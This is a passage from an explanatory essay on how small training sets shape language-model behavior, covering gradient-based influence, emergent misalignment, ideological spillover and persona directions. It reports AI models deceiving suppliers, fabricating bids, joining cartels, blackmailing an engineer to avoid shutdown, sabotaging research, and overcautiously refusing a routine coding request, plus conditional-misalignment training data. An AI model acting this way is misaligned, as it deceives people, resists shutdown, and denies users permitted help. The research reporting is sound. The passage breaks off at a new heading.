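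Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the previous version, Opus 4.7, was trained in business skills and in standing up to adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training had contributed to misaligned behavior, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8.

The difference showed up in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation from the testing company Andon Labs in which a model runs a vending machine business for a year. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers by email, negotiates prices and manages stock. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than earlier models, and that the deceptive conduct seen in those models was gone. The new model also made much less money:

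| Model | Final balance, high effort | Final balance, maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $7,971 | $10,937 |
| Opus 4.8 | $5,787 | $2,992 |

Anthropic attributes the drop to Opus 4.8 falling for scams more easily and negotiating worse deals. That makes sense if the removed training had taught the model to haggle and be suspicious. But it may not fully explain the drop, because Opus 4.8 earned less when it put in more effort, while Opus 4.7 earned more.

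In its account of the change, Anthropic doesn't say how much data was involved, and its summary of the training data lists only broad kinds of source, such as public web pages and synthetic data. Anthropic also refers to "training environments", which suggests that the model may have learned from reinforcement learning tasks rather than demonstrations. The business training could have been a few hundred examples or a large part of post-training. The case is therefore evidence that training for one purpose can have a side effect on honesty, but not that a small set is enough to cause one.

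Even as evidence of a side effect, this case relies heavily on Anthropic's word. The company doesn't describe the experiment that led it to blame the business training, and comparing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 can't show that this training was the cause, because other parts of the training may also have changed. Andon Labs had also found deceptive behavior in Opus 4.6, so the business training in Opus 4.7 may not have been the only cause. The published examples come from a business simulation, so they don't show whether the dishonesty spread to other subjects. Anthropic's launch announcement for Opus 4.8 says the model is about four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to let flaws in its own code pass without comment, but doesn't connect this to removing the business training.

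Some of the old behavior soon returned. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published two weeks after the one for Opus 4.8, describes another round of tests by Andon Labs. Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted lower prices, and it planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so that it could control the rival's prices, though its instructions did say that only the most profitable agents would avoid being shut down. Anthropic compares this conduct to that of Opus 4.7 but doesn't say what in the training might have caused it. When Opus 4.8 came out, the company had said it was working on new training to improve business skills while keeping the model honest. In August, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had set a Vending-Bench record, with a mean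 final balance of $11,182, while fabricating supplier bids.

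## Why does a small set win where other data is thin?

A model can misbehave in situations where it has few or no training examples to guide it. For example, Anthropic found that Claude 4, its leading model family in 2025, misbehaved in tests of a kind that its safety training had hardly covered.

### With no examples, the pretraining prior decides

The tests placed Claude in fictional scenarios as an agent with tools such as email, where it could protect its goals by doing something unethical. In one test, it could blackmail an engineer to prevent its own shutdown. In the other two, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across the three tests.

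Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

1. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless was accidentally encouraging misconduct.
2. The misconduct was a bad generalization from other training, such as training in skills.
3. The safety training had a gap, so Claude fell back on its pretraining prior.

They concluded that the third was largely responsible. The great majority of the safety data was ordinary chat without tools. That had been enough for earlier models, which people mostly used for chat, but it gave Claude little guidance on what to do after finding compromising information in a company's email.

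Kutasov and colleagues ran a test in which the model could sabotage cancer research. Misconduct was already fairly common when the model was called Claude, and it became much more common when they replaced that name with randomly chosen ones. They think the model treats such a prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and, drawing on its pretraining, continues it with an AI like those in science fiction. The safety training had mainly shaped a character called Claude, and under another name the model behaved even less like that character.

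The name test shows that the safety training affected only some situations, but not what determined the model's behavior in the others. It could have been science fiction or habits from training on other tasks. Training a pretrained model on stories about well-behaved AIs was a better test of the prior, and it reduced misconduct even though the fine-tuning data stayed the same. This still doesn't prove that the prior caused the original misconduct, since good examples might offset a bad habit from any source.

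Kutasov and colleagues reject the first two explanations because misconduct fell during reinforcement learning, even in a baseline model without the new safety data. But this experiment used only harmlessness tasks, not the ones that teach coding or other skills. The result is good evidence against the first explanation and weak evidence against the second.

### How training on one answer changes another

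The model starts from its pretraining prior, and each training example moves it a little away from there. How much an example changes the model's answer to another prompt depends on how similar the example is to that prompt, and we can define this similarity precisely.

Let θ be the model's parameters and p(y | x) the probability it gives to answer y after prompt x. One step of training on this pair changes the parameters to

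θ′ = θ + η ∇log p(y | x),

where η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. The gradient, ∇log p(y | x), lists how fast the answer's log-probability would rise with each parameter. Now take another prompt a and a possible answer b. To first order, its log-probability changes by

Δ log p(b | a) ≈ η ∇log p(b | a) · ∇log p(y | x).

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. It is large and positive when the same parameter changes would favor both answers, near zero when the answers depend on unrelated changes, and negative when changes that favor one answer work against the other. The approximation leaves out terms proportional to η², which are small for a single step.

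*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) illustrates this with a network that recognizes handwritten digits. One step of training on a picture of a 4 also makes the network more likely to label a 9 as a 4, because the two digits look alike. The step has almost no effect on how the network classifies a 0.

Similar effects occur in language models. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) compared versions of OLMo 2 trained with and without 67.3 million tokens of added text, of which 60.8 million came from scientific papers. The added text raised the probability of papers that neither version was trained on by 0.042 nats per token (a nat is a unit of log-probability), or about 4% for each token. Training on a particular paper added only another 0.023 nats per token, so the other papers raised its probability more than the paper itself did. Among the smaller sources, though,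 the one with more added text didn't always have the larger effect.

### A tally with invented numbers

The effects of many small training steps roughly add up. Suppose, for illustration, that a training mix contains 220 examples similar to some request, and that each pushes the model toward a particular answer with a weight of 1. The weight stands for the inner product above, and the learning rate is the same for every example. The other 940,000 examples have little to do with the request, but on balance they push the model away from that answer.

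If the other examples have an average net weight of 0.0001, their weights add up to 94, less than the small set's 220, so the small set wins. If the average is 0.001, they add up to 940, and the small set loses. The break-even average is about 0.00023. A global share of 0.02% is therefore enough only if the rest of the mix is nearly irrelevant to the request.

The average push can be as small as 0.0001 even when individual pushes are much larger, as long as they mostly cancel. Suppose that each of the 940,000 examples pushes with a strength of 0.1 in a random direction. Their total will typically be around 0.1 × √940,000, or 97. But if 50.5% of them push against the small set and 49.5% push with it, the total is 940. So the main threat to the small set's influence is a slight tendency, shared across a great many examples, to push against it.

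Such a lean can also help the small set, as the rest of CoCoNot seems to have done for Tülu 3's invention denials.

The prior enters the tally as well. Comparing two possible answers by their log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities), we get

final log-odds ≈ prior log-odds + η × (push from the small set − push from everything else).

If the prior favors the other answer by 100 to 1, the log-odds start at −4.6. With an illustrative η of 0.05, a net push of 220 − 94 = 126 adds 6.3, so the small set's answer leads by about 5 to 1. If the prior favored the other answer by 10,000 to 1, the same push would not be enough. With no relevant examples and no shared lean in the rest of the mix, the model stays about where pretraining left it, as Claude 4 seems to have done.

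This arithmetic assumes that the similarities between examples stay about the same during training. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that in fine-tuned language models, the overall pattern of similarities changes in size but little in direction. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) derives an upper bound on how far a fine-tuned model can end up from a linear approximation of this kind. The approximation is most credible when fine-tuning moves the parameters only slightly. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas developers usually use optimizers that rescale each parameter's step and carry over some momentum from earlier steps.

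Murray and colleagues didn't measure any of these weights for Tülu 3, so we can use the tally to explain how its identity prompts could have won, but not to determine whether they should have.

### Examples the model already fits stop counting

The weights in the tally can't really be constant, because an example pushes less as the model learns it. For one token, the usual training loss (called cross-entropy) is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct token. Its gradient with respect to the model's scores for the possible next tokens is

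p − e,

where **p** is now the whole list of predicted probabilities and **e** is a list with 1 for the correct token and 0 for all the others. For the correct token, the gap between prediction and target has size 1 − p. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 2%, the gap is 0.98. At 98%, it is 0.02, and the example pushes about 49 times less.

An example changes a model less when the model can already predict it well, which helps small sets a great deal. A training mix may contain 100,000 answers that the model already predicts well, and these now have little effect. An example from a thinly covered domain is more likely to be one the model can't yet predict, so it starts with nearly its full effect.

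*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found that when a model faces a question beyond its knowledge, its answer tends to resemble the answers in the fine-tuning examples that were also beyond its knowledge. If those examples have the answer "I don't know", the model becomes more likely to give that answer to other unfamiliar questions. So a fairly small part of the data can set how the model responds by default to everything it knows little about.

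The shrinking gap also limits how much a small set can do. Once the model reliably gives the intended answer, the 220 examples stop changing it, and another thousand like them would add little. If the rest of the mix then moves the model away from that answer, the gap reopens and the examples start to have an effect again. A small set that is outweighed by other data early in training can therefore still recover.

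Ren shows a version of this in a small network trained on artificial data with three categories. One data point had a label that differed from those of similar points. At first, training on these neighbors pulled the network's prediction for that point toward their category. As the network learned the neighbors, the gaps between its predictions and their labels shrank, which weakened their pull. The prediction then moved toward the point's own label.

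This is why repeated passes matter. On the first pass, many ordinary examples can outweigh a few unusual ones. After enough passes, the model predicts the ordinary examples so well that they barely change it, while it still predicts the unusual ones poorly and keeps learning from them on each pass. Tülu 3's training mix repeated its handwritten identity answers ten times, so one pass through the mix was ten passes through those answers.

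But a set that wins on its own prompts doesn't necessarily win on every similar prompt. Ren fine-tuned several language models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples at a time and tracked the probabilities of different kinds of answer. Rewordings of the correct answer became more likely early in training and then less likely, as the exact answer in the training data took probability away from them. However, the answer to one training question kept becoming more likely as an answer to other training questions. Ren hypothesizes that some hallucinations come from this kind of mix-up. It might also partly explain why Tülu 3 names its own maker when someone asks who made Claude, because the question resembles a trained one and few other examples teach a different answer.

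### Preference pairs lose force too

Direct preference optimization has a similar brake. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced this method, and its loss, given in full earlier, comes to −log σ(m). The margin m, scaled by the constant β, measures how much further the model π now separates the better answer, y₊, from the worse one, y₋, than it did at the start of this stage. Each step moves the parameters in proportion to

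β σ(−m) [∇log π(y₊|x) − ∇log π(y₋|x)].

The term in brackets makes the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely, and σ(−m) sets the pair's weight. The margin m starts at 0, so every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. When m reaches 3, the weight falls to about 0.05. If training on other pairs has pushed m down to −3, the weight is about 0.95, roughly 20 times the weight at a margin of 3. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

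So a large group of similar pairs loses its influence once the model has separated the better answer from the worse one in each, while a few unusual pairs keep theirs for longer. At the start of training, however, every pair gets the same factor of 0.5, whether or not the starting model already preferred the better answer, because m measures change from that model.

Training a model to lower the probability of an answer can also have an unwanted effect in a thin domain, which Ren calls "squeezing". In a simplified model with one-token answers, when training lowers the probability of an unlikely answer, most of the freed probability goes to the answer that was already most likely. If no demonstrations cover the subject, that answer probably comes from the pretraining prior. A preference pair that rejects an answer the model would hardly ever have given might then strengthen the prior instead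 of correcting it.

### Does a surprising text spread further?

If an example's effect comes from how surprising it is, we should be able to predict the effect by measuring the surprise before training. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) tested this with single texts.

The researchers used 1,320 short texts, nearly all written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, ranging from plain facts to scrambled words. Each contained one of twelve keywords, including "vermilion", "Tajikistan" and "haggis". They trained a model on one text at a time, substituting it for one of the eight examples in each of 20 to 40 consecutive batches. Then they looked at how the model completed other prompts on the same theme. After learning a text that linked joy with vermilion, for instance, a model wrote that polluted water was often a muddy brown "but it can also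 be vermilion".

Their measure of spread, which they call priming, is the keyword's probability after training divided by its probability before, averaged over these other prompts:

S = average of [P_after(keyword | prompt) / P_before(keyword | prompt)].

The keyword's probability at its place in the training text predicted this score better than the other seven properties measured before training. When the model had given the keyword a probability below about 1 in 1,000, training on the text affected its responses to other prompts. Above that, training hardly affected them. The relationship held in the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama model families.

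Sun and colleagues also found the relationship within each group of 110 texts that share a keyword. Texts in a group have the same test prompts, so their ratios have the same denominator and can differ only in the keyword's probability after training. The relationship within a group therefore can't be explained by rare words having more room to rise.

They then tested whether surprise was the cause. They had Gemini rewrite the 48 texts that had spread the most so that each led up to its keyword gradually. For example, a text claiming that ripe bananas are vermilion first described the color as a bright red-orange. Training on these versions cut the spread by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in the other two models, and the models still learned the original text. Because the test used the most extreme texts, the spread would have fallen somewhat on a second measurement anyway, but two other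 kinds of rewriting reduced it less. Surprise is therefore a likely cause, although the rewriting also changed other things about the texts.

The gradient argument fits this result only partly. Here are the gap at the first step and the total distance the log-probability has to travel for the model to become certain of the keyword:

| Keyword's probability before training | Gap at the first step (1 − p) | Distance to certainty (−log p) |
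|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 6.9 |
| 0.00001 | 0.99999 | 11.5 |

The gap barely changes from row to row, so it can't explain why the rarest keywords spread so much more than moderately rare ones. The distance does change, and perhaps a larger rise also makes more related answers likelier. Sun and colleagues tested this by comparing how fast models learned a text with how fast it spread over the first five steps. The two were correlated in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma, and the researchers acknowledge that they still don't understand the mechanism.

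Another of their results suggests that a model can learn a text with little spread. When they discarded the largest 8% of the parameter changes from training, PaLM 2 retained what it had learned from the text, but the spread fell by a median of 96%.

The relationship was already visible after the model had been trained on the text three times, even when the text appeared in only one of every 20 batches, or one example in 160. Pretraining had presumably included plenty about the color of sand and water, but that didn't prevent the effect, perhaps because little in the fine-tuning data counteracted it. A text about a color had a much weaker influence on prompts about countries or jobs. Even one example in 160 is 0.6% of the fine-tuning examples, a far larger share than that of Tülu 3's small sets.

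No one seems to have repeated the experiment directly, but later work has made related predictions. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned a model on the identifiers of terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for describing what genes do. The model learned only 5.8% of the terms that it had previously got wrong and that were not in the fine-tuning data. It was much more likely to learn the 40 terms whose identifiers it had sometimes produced before fine-tuning when sampled with a lot of randomness.

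The more probable answers benefited here, which is compatible with Sun and colleagues' apparently opposite finding because the two studies measured different things. Sun and colleagues measured how surprising the trained text was, and this study measured how close the model already was to an answer it was never taught. Both can matter, since in the log-odds formula the surprise affects the push and the closeness is the starting point.

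*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) looked at traits instead of facts. It compared several ways to predict how fine-tuning a model toward one trait would change its other traits. The best predictor was the result of the same experiment on different models, with a correlation of 0.71. This finding is useful to a developer who can do a trial run, but it doesn't test whether surprise drives the spread.

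### Examples rarely show where a behavior should stop

Post-training examples show that a behavior should occur, but they rarely show all the conditions under which it should or shouldn't. Murray and colleagues call this underspecification. It is a problem with the data itself, so even a complete theory of gradients would not remove it.

Tülu 3's identity prompts are consistent with at least two rules. The model could answer "Ai2" only when a user asks who made it, or whenever a user asks who made any AI model. Both rules give the right answer to every identity prompt, so the prompts alone can't determine which one the model learns. Its answer to a question about who made Claude depends on how similar that question is to the trained ones, on the model's prior, and on the rest of the training data.

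An example on the far side of the boundary, such as a question about who made Claude with the answer "Anthropic", would distinguish the two rules. In a well-covered domain, other datasets often supply such examples without anyone planning it. Ordinary conversations about history, for instance, will probably include both true and false claims. In a thinly covered domain, a developer has to think of the boundary and write examples for it, as Murray and colleagues did when they added true invention claims to Tülu 3's data.

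Their tests of commercial models revealed what look like many kinds of misplaced boundaries. When a user wrote about accidentally locking a son in his room, Claude Opus 4.5 could treat the message as an amusing riddle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a routine request for a PHP function called "purchaseVoucher", apparently because the financial terms looked suspicious. These responses would make sense for an actual riddle and an attempted fraud, respectively. The training data isn't public, so no one outside the companies can check which examples, if any, taught the models to respond this way.

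Claude 4's misconduct may be the same problem in the opposite direction. Its safety examples showed good behavior in chats, which fit both a rule to behave well everywhere and a rule to behave well in chats. The developers wanted the first, but the model's behavior with tools was closer to the second. Kutasov and colleagues later added tool definitions to some of the chat-based safety training without changing the users' requests. The tools were useless for those requests, but the model's behavior in the agent tests improved faster.

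## When does the effect spread beyond the domain?

The side effects in Tülu 3 stayed fairly close to the topics of its training data. Identity prompts changed its answers about other companies' models, and denials of false inventions changed its answers about true ones. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, found that a set of about the same size can have much broader effects. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 questions and answers about economics, and the views it expressed on criminal justice, medicine and personal relationships shifted too. They call this ideological generalization.

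### Two hundred answers about economics

The questions were academic, such as what determines the best tax base. Each had a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer, and each kind of answer formed its own training set. The right-leaning answer on the tax base focuses on the risk that taxing capital discourages investment, while the left-leaning one focuses on the concentration of wealth at the top. All the answers are dry, technical and factually defensible, and all passed moderation.

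Graham and colleagues then asked each fine-tuned model and the original about ten other topics. A judge, also GPT-4.1, scored the answers from 0 (right-wing) to 1 (left-wing). The shift on a topic is

Δ = average score after fine-tuning − average score before,

and the breadth of the effect is the range of topics on which Δ differs reliably from zero. The right-leaning set moved all ten topics to the right, by 0.20 on average, and the left-leaning set moved all ten to the left, by 0.19. Answers about hobbies such as jigsaw puzzles barely moved. A language model may be a biased judge of politics, so the team also used 159 forced choices that needed no judge. The right-leaning model picked the left-wing option 23% of the time, the balanced one 60% and the left-leaning one 84%.

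The team asked the models neutrally worded questions about eight subjects, such as immigrants and gay marriage, 20 times each. The right-leaning model gave extreme answers 28% of the time, and some of them attributed differences between racial groups to heredity. The original and balanced models gave none. The right-leaning model's rate ranged from 0% on two subjects to 70% on another, so the average is only a rough guide.

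When the team rewrote the right-leaning answers in ChatGPT's usual conversational style but kept the content, the rate of extreme answers fell from 28% to 2%. The average shift fell much less, from 0.20 to 0.13.

On 85 prompts that mostly pushed for right-wing extremism, though, the conversational version scored 0.29 for extremity and the academic version 0.28, compared with 0.09 for the original model. The model trained on balanced answers also scored 0.28, so right-wing content can't explain most of the increase. Perhaps fine-tuning on academic answers of any kind makes GPT-4.1 more willing to go along with a leading question.

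Even smaller sets had broad effects. Fifty answers to workplace questions, written in the style of a diversity-minded HR consultant, moved GPT-4.1 about 90% as far to the left as the left-leaning economics answers did. A set can also have a harmful side effect even if every fact in it is correct. A model trained on 100 accurate answers about food safety in the voice of a wellness magazine pushed back less when users described dangerous delusions or plans, such as skipping chemotherapy (its score fell from 0.74 to 0.58). A model trained on accurate answers in a scientific tone pushed back slightly more than the original model.

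### Is fine-tuning worse than prompting?

A model can also pick up a slant from examples in its prompt, which is called few-shot prompting. Graham and colleagues define amplification as the extra shift from fine-tuning. For comparison, they gave the original model five training examples and told it to keep the same style and values on all topics. These are the average shifts, with negative numbers meaning a move to the right:

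| Examples | Method | Economics | Ten other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | Five in the prompt | −0.21 | −0.01 |
| Right-leaning | Fine-tuning on the set | −0.26 | −0.21 |
| Left-leaning | Five in the prompt | +0.17 | +0.15 |
| Left-leaning | Fine-tuning on the set | +0.24 | +0.21 |

On economics, examples in the prompt had most of the effect of fine-tuning. On other topics, the right-leaning examples had almost no effect in the prompt, while the left-leaning ones had over two thirds of the effect of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore greatly amplified the effect of the right-leaning examples on other topics, but only modestly amplified that of the left-leaning ones. GPT-4.1 already leans left, so a prompt may not be enough to move it right. Some of the gap may also come from the amount of data, since the prompt had five examples and fine-tuning used 200.

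The same lean may explain why diluting the data affected the two models differently. The team added 200 ordinary assistant examples, on subjects such as programming, to each set of 200 economics answers. The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift and still differed reliably from the original on all ten topics. The right-leaning model kept only a tenth of its shift and differed reliably on two. The log-odds formula would predict this if the pretraining prior, or earlier post-training, favors the left-wing answer. The diluted mix was still half economics, however, whereas 200 examples in Tülu 3's mix would be about one in 4,700.

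The replication on Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3 is only partly convincing, because the balanced set moved the model's open-ended answers to the right by 0.06, further than the right-leaning set, which moved them by 0.04. The left-leaning set moved them to the left by 0.09. The forced choices came out in the expected order. Gemma picked the left-wing option 39% of the time before fine-tuning, 32% after the balanced set and 21% after the right-leaning one.

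### Emergent misalignment

A better-known side effect is emergent misalignment, in which training on bad answers in one narrow area makes a model behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began praising dictators and recommending crimes when asked about unrelated topics (Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training prompts presented the insecure code as material for a security course, so the code alone can't explain it.

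Most later experiments also used about 6,000 examples, 30 times as many as Graham and colleagues, so they are weaker evidence about very small sets. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) required at least 4,000 examples for their comparison in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, so that a weak result would be less likely to reflect a lack of data.

But most of those 6,000 examples may be unnecessary. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the examples (295) had at least as much effect. A single pass through 1% (59) was not enough, but the 59 most influential examples produced most of the effect when repeated to match the original number of training steps. As in the LIMA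 experiments, these examples were the only fine-tuning data.

### How much of the data has to be bad?

In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, each from coding, finance, health or law, with 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the answers correct. In their charts, general misalignment becomes noticeable in finance, health and law only when fewer than 25% of the answers are correct. In coding, it doesn't appear at any of the tested proportions. Performance within finance, health and law rises sharply between 10% and 25% correct and then levels off.

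I would be an easy mistake to treat these thresholds as settled.

The paper's abstract says that 10–25% wrong data does not harm moral alignment, but its discussion says that dangerous and misaligned outputs rise tenfold at those levels. The "100% correct" point in the charts is GPT-4o without fine-tuning, so there is no model trained only on correct answers for comparison. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) supports the broader point that misalignment depends on the fraction of incorrect data. It also reports that further training on 200 benign examples fully suppressed the effect in a model trained on insecure code.

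Low rates of misbehavior on general questions can be misleading, though. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on 6,000 recipes, where every fish recipe was poisonous and the rest were safe. When fish recipes made up 20% of the set, the model seemed aligned on the standard questions but misbehaved when a prompt involved fish or the sea. Adding good recipes for other dishes made the bad behavior harder to find but didn't remove it.

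### A character the model already has

Training a model on insecure code can make it praise dictators. One explanation is that the model can already imitate many personas, and training on bad answers strengthens a reckless or malicious one, which the model then uses on every subject.

Nadaf tested this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model. Nadaf gave the model the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful, so the difference in the model's internal states reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Nadaf extracted the main directions of this difference in four unrelated domains. Before any training on bad advice, the directions from different domains overlapped 657 times as much as random directions would.

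Nadaf then removed these directions from the model's internal states throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. The rate of misaligned answers to general questions was 0%, compared with 27.7% after normal fine-tuning and 27.5% when Nadaf removed random directions instead. Adding the directions to the original model, with no fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

This is good evidence that the persona directions are involved. But the model without them also failed to learn the bad advice, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn a narrow bad habit without the habit spreading. Removing the directions after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, so much of it may not have depended on them by then.

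Other results fit the persona account less well. If the model treats bad answers as evidence about the speaker's character, training on insecure code should cause more misalignment than training on the same code written for a security course. In Nadaf's own runs it didn't. The misalignment rates were 1.8–5.2% for the insecure code and 4.5–8.0% for the educational version. Bad advice from several domains should also cause more misalignment than the same amount from one, because it is stronger evidence of a bad character. The rate was 27% when the bad data covered four domains and averaged 15% for single domains, but the difference wasn't statistically reliable.

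A persona would explain some of the odd patterns in the ideology experiments. A model trained on a classical music snob's opinions moved right on personal relationships but slightly left on the environment, a mix of views a particular professor might hold. Still, Graham and colleagues say they don't really know the mechanism.

### Why small updates can have wide effects

In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues offer a more general explanation that doesn't involve personas. It builds on the inner product from the previous section, which measures how much training on one example changes the answer to another prompt. A few training examples can push the parameters only in a few directions. If all of those directions also affect the model's outputs elsewhere, the model can't fit the examples without changing those outputs.

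They prove this for training with a squared-error loss, provided that the model is smooth enough and fine-tuning moves the parameters only a little. In simplified form,

average squared change elsewhere ≥ c (γ‖r‖ / σ)².

Here r is the gap between the model's original outputs and the training targets, σ is the most that a unit-sized change in the parameters can alter the outputs on the training examples, and c is a constant. Training on the examples can move the parameters in certain directions, and the overlap γ measures the effect elsewhere of the direction that has the least. If γ is large, even that direction matters elsewhere, so some spillover is unavoidable. The bound is most informative for very small training sets. It weakens as the set grows, because a larger set is more likely to allow a direction with little effect elsewhere.

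Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on linear models and small neural networks. Penalizing parameter changes made the updates smaller, but large overlap still produced large spillover. Spillover also grew when the other inputs were farther from the training examples. For the linear model, this growth is partly a result of the setup, because the more distant inputs were also larger and a linear model multiplies any parameter change by the size of the input.

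The theorem doesn't establish whether the changes elsewhere will be harmful, and nobody has measured γ for emergent misalignment in a large language model. The two explanations are compatible, since the overlapping directions could represent a persona.

### Some models barely change

If spread depends on what a model has already learned, the same data should affect different models differently. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behavior outside the training domain. They measured each change as a fraction of the room left for the behavior to get worse:

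shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

Here are the averages over the 13 datasets for five of the models:

| Model | All eight behaviors | Deception | Dangerous content | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.643 | 0.438 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.275 | 0.127 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.105 | 0.005 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.032 | 0.011 |
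| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Gemma-4-31B looks nearly immune on average, but it became much more deceptive. The usual eight questions can miss such changes. Models trained on insecure code averaged zero on those questions, even though discrimination had increased by 0.18.

Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, possibly because of how the team trained it. They used LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of the whole model, and in 48 of this model's 64 layers the add-ons didn't reach the part that combines information across tokens. At the other extreme, Ministral lost nearly seven percentage points on capability tests, so some of its bad answers may reflect lost competence. The team also trained each model only once on each dataset.

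Model size doesn't reliably predict which models are vulnerable. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship, but *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity. It found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, both above 200 billion parameters. A single model's susceptibility can also change during pretraining. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), fine-tuning on the same insecure code made some checkpoints of a model more misaligned and others slightly safer.

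Within a single model, however, what it learned before fine-tuning does seem to matter. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use a model's internal states on particular questions before fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards.

### What keeps a behavior in its domain?

The best-supported predictor is how strongly the model learns the behavior in the first place. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain, then measured how often they did so in others. For each pair of domains, the results lay close to a line,

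Φ⁻¹(rate outside) ≈ a + b Φ⁻¹(rate inside),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, and a and b are fitted constants. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the penalty on large weights mostly moved a model along the line. These settings reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less, which agrees with the small-model experiments on spillover.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports more encouraging results: models mastered the task before they became misaligned, and stopping training early avoided misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of task performance. These results may be compatible with the earlier finding, because performing a task well isn't the same as showing a bad trait often.

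Restricting which layers can change limits the spread more than adjusting the other settings does. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the last three layers on unsafe medical advice, the slope b for unsafe advice on home repairs was 0.37, compared with 0.63 when they trained only the first three. Containment also depends on the behavior. Sycophancy was about as common outside the training domain as inside it, whichever layers they trained.

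How far the effect spreads also depends on the prompts in the training data. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) covers four behaviors in two models, each trained under a fixed system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). The further that prompt was from the model's default persona, the less the behavior spread to other contexts. This only ranks prompts relative to one another, and it doesn't extend straightforwardly to the tone of the answers. In the ideology experiments, the effect spread less when the training answers were in ChatGPT's usual tone than when they were academic.

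These predictors all come from experiments where the problematic examples made up much, and usually all, of the fine-tuning data. No one has tested them on a few hundred examples in a full post-training mix. The business training in Claude Opus 4.7 may have had a broad side effect in a real mix, but its size is unknown. Murray and colleagues found the side effects in Tülu 3 by starting from odd answers. They did not test whether 250 denials of inventions had changed the model's views on unrelated subjects.

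## Can developers steer a model with small sets?

Models often generalize too little from good examples, even though they can generalize further from bad ones than developers want. To stop Claude from resorting to blackmail, sabotage and false accusations in their tests, Kutasov and colleagues first trained it on similar scenarios, but this hardly worked.

Researchers had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They kept about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the assistant resisted the temptation, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. The method worked even less well when they selected transcripts with the model that scored answers in Claude's reinforcement learning, perhaps because that model was no better than Claude at judging such situations.

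### Right answers with and without reasons

The team then changed the answers by adding instructions to the system prompt during generation, such as to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, and deleting these instructions before training. The new answers were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation, while the old ones often just ignored the temptation. Training on the best version cut misconduct to about 3%, and increasing the data to 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%. The number of transcripts doesn't explain the difference, since the results were similar when each dataset had 8,000.

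Underspecification may be part of the reason. An assistant that ignores a compromising email and continues its work has behaved well, but a model trained on this response could learn many different rules from it, including "finish the assigned task". A response that explains why blackmail is wrong fits fewer rules.

### Advice on other people's dilemmas

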